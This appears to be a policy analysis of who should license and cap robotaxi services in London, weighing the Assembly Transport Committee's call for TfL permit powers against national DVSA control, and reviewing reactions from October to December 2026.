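London's traffic totals roughly 20 billion miles a year. If the Mayor would accept an increase of no more than 0.5 per cent, robotaxis could add 100 million miles. Waymo's American cars each drive about 69,000 miles a year, so the cap would be about 1,450 cars. This is cautious because it assumes that no robotaxi trip replaces a trip in another car. If half their miles replaced existing traffic, the same limit would allow about 2,900 cars. But if most of the cars worked in the West End, they could slow buses there even with London's total traffic within the limit, so TfL might need a separate limit for the centre.

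TfL also could not treat a robotaxi as equivalent to a private hire car. Each Waymo car may do the work of nearly three full-time drivers, and Uber estimates about four, according to Richardson (2026), in *BusinessLDN response to the London Assembly Transport Committee investigation*. A cap of 1,450 robotaxis could therefore provide as many rides as 4,000 to 6,000 full-time drivers.

If TfL issued permits, it could limit each company's fleet through permit conditions. A separate power to cap fleets would matter mainly for setting a total across all the companies, which TfL would then have to divide between them. Allocating it first come, first served would reward whichever company launched earliest, perhaps before anyone knew which service was best. TfL could instead reserve part of the total for companies that carried wheelchair users or served outer London.

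How a company uses its cars may matter to drivers as much as how many it has. Richardson cited Uber's finding that drivers' hourly earnings fell in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where they compete with a separate robotaxi network. In Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix, where customers can get a robotaxi or a human driver through the same app, trips increased and earnings stayed about the same. Uber runs that shared app, so it benefits from the finding, and the cities differ in many other ways. The finding is also somewhat at odds with YipitData's small sample, in which Waymo seemed to take very few trips from Uber drivers. TfL could ask Uber for the underlying figures before favouring one business model.

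### The case for keeping permits national

The DfT argues for national permits on grounds of consistency and expertise, which the Law Commissions had also emphasised. Connick, the DfT official who answered the committee's questions in June, accepted that London had a "unique and complex transport environment" but argued that the present system already gave local authorities influence over matters such as the road network.

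The argument about consistency is strongest for the car itself, but the committee's recommendation, as reported, covers only passenger permits. National agencies would still decide whether a car could drive itself safely, and the Department for Transport would still set requirements on matters such as hacking, software updates and electromagnetic interference.

The national agencies could also still restrict the car. Each car needs a special order during the pilots, and the Vehicle Certification Agency attaches safety and operating conditions to that order. If a software fault in London could also affect cars in Leeds, the national authorities could act without waiting for the two cities.

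If TfL issued permits, there would no longer be a single standard for the companies that carry the passengers. The DVSA already monitors lorry and bus operators, and in *Automated passenger service permits* the DfT argues that this experience prepares it to monitor self-driving services. The DVSA would also see complaints from several cities and might spot a pattern that TfL could not. If more than 200 English councils each issued permits, many would rarely see an application, and companies could face very different demands. This would be much less of a problem if only TfL got the power, because it already regulates the country's largest private hire trade. But Greater Manchester and other large cities would probably ask for the same power, and the government would need a rule to decide which of them qualified.

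TfL also has a conflict of interest, because it collects bus and Tube fares and robotaxis might take some of its passengers. The conflict already exists with the veto, but it would be more serious if TfL could also suspend a rival, so companies would need an independent appeal.

#### What the industry asked for

The two industry submissions oppose local control less than one might expect. Both predate the committee's report, so neither is a reply to its recommendation.

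techUK, whose members include companies preparing to launch in London, wanted national approval of vehicle safety and local decisions about the service. It asked TfL and the Mayor to publish guidance early and build up their own expertise. Its objection was to "fragmented local variation", and it wanted TfL to be consistent with national guidelines and with other authorities. TfL could meet much of that by using the DVSA's forms and definitions and adding requirements only where London's roads or policies justified them.

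Writing for the business group BusinessLDN, Richardson went further towards the committee's position. He wanted TfL to shape how the services operate from the start, with clear criteria, indicative timetables for decisions and strong controls on empty miles. He also proposed a forum in which companies, boroughs, disability groups and the emergency services would oversee the rollout together. He listed "the issuing of permits" among the Mayor's and TfL's roles. That is wrong under current law, but it gives little reason to think BusinessLDN would be alarmed if they gained the power.

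Richardson warned that long uncertainty, fragmented decisions or unnecessary restrictions could deter investment and send companies to other cities first. The risk is real but hard to measure, and all three ventures were still testing in London in the autumn despite having no guidance from TfL. It is also unclear whether the warning counts for or against giving TfL the permit power. Companies now have to satisfy both the DVSA and TfL, and the change would leave them with one fewer body to deal with. But the change itself could cause uncertainty if companies did not know whether a permit issued in 2026 would remain valid, so the government would need to say early that existing permits would last their full term.

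There is also a safety argument for starting early. techUK reported that companies had tested in London since 2017 without a serious incident, and cited data from abroad showing that driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The London tests had people ready to take over, so the record is reassuring about how companies run tests but is little evidence of how safe the cars are without a driver. The data from abroad are much stronger evidence of that, and are a reason for whoever holds the permit power to allow a pilot.

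### What San Francisco could and could not do

In California, two state bodies control robotaxis, and neither needs a city's consent. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a company's cars may operate without a human driver, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers.

In August 2023 the commission voted three to one to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire department and transport agency had objected that the cars blocked traffic and got in the way of fire crews. Jeff Tumlin, a witness to the London committee, ran the transport agency at the time. San Francisco could submit evidence, publish its own incident records and go to court, but it could not stop the expansion.

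A regulator outside the city can be quick and tough after a serious crash. About a week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had Cruise halve its fleet. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits that October, three weeks after one of the cars dragged a pedestrian. But San Francisco had complained mostly about smaller, repeated disruptions, which did not stop the commission from approving the expansion.

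| | San Francisco | London now | London if TfL issued the permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| City can block a new service | No | Yes | Yes |
| City can limit the fleet at the start | No | Yes, by refusing a larger one | Yes |
| City can cut the fleet after launch | No | No | Yes |
| City can suspend the service | No | No | Yes |

London is therefore much better placed than San Francisco before a service starts, but the two are in a similar position once it is running. The comparison supports the committee's concern about the period after launch, though it is weak support for calling TfL powerless.

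San Francisco had influence where it controlled something the companies wanted. The city owns its airport, and in September 2025 the airport gave Waymo a permit that allowed testing first and public rides only later. TfL could use its consent similarly, by agreeing to a small service first and a larger one after good results. Unlike TfL, the airport can also withdraw its permission.

Another difference is that San Francisco had no power over app-based rides to lose when robotaxis arrived. Californian cities license traditional taxis, but the state already regulated Uber and Lyft. TfL does license Uber, which helps explain why the Assembly sees the permit scheme as a step backwards for London.

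### Who should decide, and what they should decide

A reader can accept the committee's verdict without supporting its request for powers, or the reverse, and many of the arguments apply to only one of the two. An enthusiast for robotaxis might want TfL to issue permits because TfL could fit the cars around buses and stations. A sceptic might prefer that the DVSA issue them, fearing that a future Mayor would be too keen on the technology.

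| Argument | Who should decide? | What should they decide? |
|---|---|---|
| American safety results may not apply to London | Says little, since either body could weigh them | Start small and collect local evidence |
| The same car should meet the same standard everywhere | A national agency, for the car | Says nothing about how many cars London needs |
| Robotaxis may add traffic and delay buses | Favours TfL, which manages main roads and plans bus services | Limit fleets and empty miles |
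| TfL cannot act after launch | Favours TfL, or a duty on the DVSA to act on its requests | Says nothing about whether to launch |
| Delay may drive away investment | Favours whichever body decides faster | Decide sooner, which could still mean refusing |
| More Londoners oppose the cars than support them | Favours the Mayor, whom Londoners elect | Be cautious, though opinion may change |

The most important argument for transferring the powers is that TfL lacks control after launch, and the pilots could test it. TfL could record each problem it reports to the DVSA, how long the DVSA takes to respond and whether the problem stops. If the DVSA deals with a blocked bus lane within days, ministers will have a good case for keeping the permits national and fixing the remaining gaps by agreement. If TfL is still making the same complaint three months later, the committee will have much better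 evidence for its second recommendation than it had in October.

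## Responses from October to December 2026

Most of the people who welcomed the committee's report in October already wanted tighter control of robotaxis or had helped to write it, so their praise is weak evidence that the report would persuade anyone else. In the following weeks, the Mayor asked the government for more powers over the cars, and the full London Assembly asked the Mayor and TfL for research into a different way of using them.

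### Reactions in the first week

Elly Baker, deputy chair of the committee that produced the report, endorsed it on 12 October, the day it was published, in a statement that GMB London released with its own welcome. She called for "a more considered approach from all levels of government" to protect livelihoods. The Mayor and the government are both Labour, so she was also addressing her own party.

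Baker was ready to refuse robotaxis that did not meet the needs of all Londoners. Few services would pass that test if it were applied literally, and most private hire cars would fail it on wheelchair access alone. A more workable test would be whether a robotaxi service left any group worse off than it is now, for example by putting black cabs out of business.

Charles Wright, writing in OnLondon on 15 October, was the most enthusiastic commentator. He thought the report "could prove to be a decisive intervention" and found its case for local control persuasive. He argued that London had time to deal with the committee's doubts because no company had formally applied for a permit. That time could be short, since TfL has six weeks to answer once the DVSA asks for consent, whether or not it has settled its policy.

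Wright's view of TfL's powers seems to have shifted over the year. In July he wrote in *How will 'robotaxis' work in London?* that TfL had significant scope to restrict where and when a service ran and how many cars it used. By October he thought it unclear how far TfL could enforce such conditions, and he quoted Christina Calderato's evidence that TfL would have no continuing role. Both accounts are right, because the July one describes TfL's powers before it gives consent and the October one describes them afterwards.

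He was less careful about public opinion. He wrote that Londoners seemed to support the committee's approach, and cited the YouGov survey in which more people opposed robotaxis than supported them. Those figures measure opinions of the cars, and someone who opposes robotaxis may not care which public body issues the permits.

Christian Wolmar, who has written a book against driverless cars, praised the report on 19 October. He said the committee had examined the companies' safety claims in depth, which the government had failed to do. He agreed that London needed more democratic control, supported a cap on numbers, and urged ministers to read the report before they allowed the cars.

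His complaint that there had been "no informed discussion" in national government is too strong. The Law Commissions consulted three times before recommending the permits, and the DfT commissioned research on what passengers lose when there is no driver. He has a stronger case on congestion, which the Commissions left unsettled.

Wolmar's prediction that the cars will prove unworkable in crowded London streets is also hard to reconcile with his prediction that thousands of drivers will lose their jobs. If the cars cannot get past Holborn station, they will not take much work from drivers. A company could fail in the centre and still succeed in the suburbs, but then the effects on jobs and traffic would be smaller than he describes and in different places.

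### The case from the industry

Waymo, Wayve, Uber and Freenow do not appear to have responded publicly to the report by 6 December. Freenow and Baidu continued with their plans and showed their car in London ten days after the report was published. The best guide to the industry's likely response is what its representatives told the committee during the inquiry.

techUK called in July for London to approve the services. Its submission drew on the experience of members that were preparing to launch, and it said the British framework would be the "most comprehensive and secure in the world" once complete. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who fears a free-for-all. But the framework will not be complete until the second half of 2027, so the same argument could support waiting until then.

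The business group BusinessLDN wanted London to become a global leader in using the technology responsibly. In its submission, it said TfL should set a framework under which the services supported Vision Zero, helped to cut carbon emissions and fitted in with public transport. These tests were close to the committee's own.

The committee and BusinessLDN therefore disagree less about the tests than about what London should do while the answers are uncertain. The committee wants companies to show that London would benefit before it welcomes them. BusinessLDN assumes the services are coming and wants TfL to prepare for them.

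An operator could fairly repeat Waymo's objection that delay can lead to injuries. At the injury rates discussed earlier, delaying a fleet of 100 cars by a year would mean roughly 8 to 21 more injury crashes, if the robotaxis would have replaced human-driven miles one for one and been as safe as in America.

Waiting is a loss for the people involved, and the committee's supporters should acknowledge that. The loss would be much greater with a fleet of several thousand, but nobody is proposing to start with that many vehicles.

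By the start of November, EconoTimes had reported that Spain had cleared Waymo to test and that the company aimed to carry passengers in Madrid in 2027. This gives some support to BusinessLDN's warning that companies could launch in other cities first. However, a company that wants to work across Europe would need to go to Madrid at some point anyway, so Waymo's Spanish plans should not be attributed to the committee.

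### Sadiq Khan asks for more powers

According to EconoTimes, the *Guardian* reported on 1 November that Khan was lobbying for TfL to have more powers over automated vehicles. He raised the possibility of a cap because the cars could affect congestion, air quality and the livelihoods of taxi and private hire drivers. The newspaper gave no figure for the cap and no timetable for his request.

This was a firmer position than Khan had taken before, because a cap would limit the number of robotaxis, while he had previously promised only to soften their effects. Highways News' *London’s mayor says he’ll minimise driverless effect on taxi trade* reported that he made that promise in December 2025, when he answered a written question from Alex Wilson, a Reform UK member of the Assembly, by saying he would work with the taxi trade and unions to minimise the effect on jobs. TaxiPoint's *Autonomous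 vehicle threat to 120,000 London private hire drivers raised* reported that he told the Assembly in June 2026 that the technology was both a major opportunity and a challenge.

Congestion and jobs are both good reasons to consider a cap, but air quality is a weaker one. All three ventures use battery-electric cars, which have no exhaust, although their tyres and brakes still produce particles. A robotaxi that replaced a diesel car would probably make the air cleaner, but robotaxis could make it dirtier if they replaced bus trips or held up petrol and diesel vehicles.

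Khan's request for "more powers" overlaps with the committee's, but it could mean much less than the right to issue and withdraw permits. It could mean the right to see companies' data, or to make the DVSA review a service that was causing trouble. Ministers could grant either of these more easily than control of the whole permit system. It is unclear whether the committee's report prompted the lobbying, because Khan and the DfT had disagreed about robotaxis since at least April.

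TfL has repeatedly asked for the power to cap private hire vehicles without getting it, as TaxiPoint noted in August, which is a discouraging precedent. But Khan, who chairs TfL's board, can limit the first robotaxi fleets without waiting for ministers, because TfL can refuse consent on the grounds that London already has enough robotaxis. TfL's guidance could state the total it would normally accept across all companies during the pilots, while allowing exceptions so that each application still got proper consideration. This would work as a cap while companies were arriving, but it would not let TfL shrink a fleet it had already accepted, which is the main reason for Khan to want a new law.

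### The government under Andy Burnham

In mid-July, before Andy Burnham became prime minister, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) asked him to pause the rollout as a priority and accused American technology firms of using Londoners as "guinea pigs", according to Morning Star's *Taxi drivers' union calls on Burnham to halt driverless car trials*. Waymo and Uber are American, but Wayve is British and Baidu is Chinese.

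The DfT's response later that month was non-committal. *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis* quoted a spokesperson as saying the department was working closely with TfL "ahead of any future pilots". The word "any" left open whether there would be pilots, though the press officer may simply have been cautious.

In October, commentators gave conflicting impressions of the new government's attitude to the rollout. Wright wrote that Burnham's team seemed to have been uneasy about its pace, and linked to a report in the *Financial Times*. Four days later Wolmar described ministers as keen to impose the cars on the public. His main example was Heidi Alexander's forecast of new jobs, which shows enthusiasm for the industry, but ministers could want Wayve to succeed and still prefer a slower start in London. The DfT was still projecting thousands of jobs and billions of pounds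 for the economy by 2035 when EconoTimes wrote about the scheme in November.

Wright (2026) asked in the subheading of his 3 November newsletter, *Town Halls v City Hall over the 'Tourist Tax'*, "Robotaxi rollout pause on the way?" The question does not show that ministers had decided on a pause.

A pause in permits would change little on London's streets at first, because neither the current tests nor Uber's supervised rides need permits. It would affect the driverless services that companies hope to start in 2027 and delay the evidence that only those services can provide.

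The same newsletter reported that the Chancellor had used the Budget to announce new sources of money for mayors, including a share of business rates and income tax, and had widened the possible uses of a planned tax on overnight visitors. The Mayor, not the boroughs, would decide how to spend London's visitor tax. These measures are a better clue to how Burnham's government might treat the committee's request, because they show that it was willing to move some important decisions from Whitehall to mayors. Safety regulation is harder to devolve than money, though, because devolving it could lead to different vehicle standards in different cities.

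Ministers have little time if they want to include London's requests in the full system. The rules for the pilot permits came into force almost ten months after consultation began. If new regulations took as long, consultation would have to start by early March 2027 for them to be in force by the end of that year. TfL would probably also need a bill to be passed before it could issue permits, which might take longer.

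### The Assembly's December call for research

On 3 December the London Assembly called on the Mayor and TfL to research a "public transport-led model" for autonomous vehicle technology. Members were due to question the Mayor and TfL's Commissioner about transport at a full Assembly meeting that day, according to the Assembly's *Big Transport questions for the Mayor & Commissioner tomorrow* (2026).

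The committee had already asked TfL to research a longer-term vision. In December the full Assembly backed the idea and addressed its call to the Mayor as well, who can set TfL's priorities. The call is still not binding, but Khan could act on it without a new law or the DfT's agreement while he waits for an answer about powers.

Part of the request dates from 2018, when the committee asked TfL to review what autonomous buses would mean for London. The technology has improved greatly since then, so a new study would have much more evidence to draw on, including Oslo's experience.

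"Public transport-led" could describe several different services. TfL could run driverless buses on existing routes, run small shuttles from suburban streets to stations, or pay a robotaxi company to carry people where the bus service is poor. TfL already knows the costs and passenger numbers of its bus routes, so it could compare driverless buses with its current service. The shuttles and robotaxis are harder to judge without a trial, because some of their passengers would be making journeys they do not currently make.

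The research would also have to establish whether a vehicle still needs staff on board. Much of the saving from a driverless bus comes from not paying the driver. If TfL keeps someone aboard to help wheelchair users and deal with trouble, most of that saving could disappear, although that person could give passengers their full attention. A study would be misleading if it combined the savings of an unstaffed bus with the safety of a staffed one.

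TfL would also have a conflict of interest if it hired the operator, because it would be deciding whether to consent to a service it had designed and was paying for, while also judging that service's commercial rivals. Publishing the same criteria for TfL's service and its rivals would help, as would letting someone outside TfL assess TfL's service.

### Formal replies and TfL's guidance

The various requests need answers from different people, and several do not depend on ministers.

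| Request | Who made it | Who could agree to it | New Act needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let TfL issue and withdraw permits and limit fleets | Transport Committee | Ministers and Parliament | Probably |
| Give TfL more powers, possibly including a cap | Khan | Ministers, and perhaps Parliament | Depends on the powers |
| Put clear requirements on safety, access and data in the consent guidance | Transport Committee | TfL | No |
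| Plan for drivers who may lose work | Transport Committee and the GMB | TfL and the DfT | No, to begin planning |
| Research a public transport-led model | London Assembly | The Mayor and TfL | No |

It is unclear whether the Mayor, TfL or the DfT had formally answered the committee by 6 December. Khan's lobbying is not a formal answer, since he could agree with the committee about powers but reject its advice on how TfL should use them. Less than eight weeks had passed since publication, and the committee has had slow replies before. The London Assembly lists the written replies to the 2018 report alongside that report. A similar reply this time would be most useful if it addressed each recommendation separately and gave a date for any work that TfL agreed to do.

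TfL's guidance on consent matters more in the short term. The London Assembly Transport Committee had no publication date for the guidance in October, and it is unclear whether TfL had published it by 6 December.

In a general policy from 2025, TfL identified five outcomes that it wanted self-driving services to support, and said it was considering the needs of all its customers as it developed a longer-term approach. The policy sets out TfL's priorities, but it is not the promised guidance on consent. A company planning a fleet of 50 cars also needs to know how many empty miles TfL would tolerate, what data it would have to hand over, and what would lead TfL to refuse consent.

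Caroline Russell wanted the guidance to focus on the "public purpose of our streets". That is a good principle, but applicants cannot show that they meet it until TfL sets a measurable test, such as a limit on delays to buses. If a company applies before then, TfL will have to work out its tests and apply them in the same few weeks.
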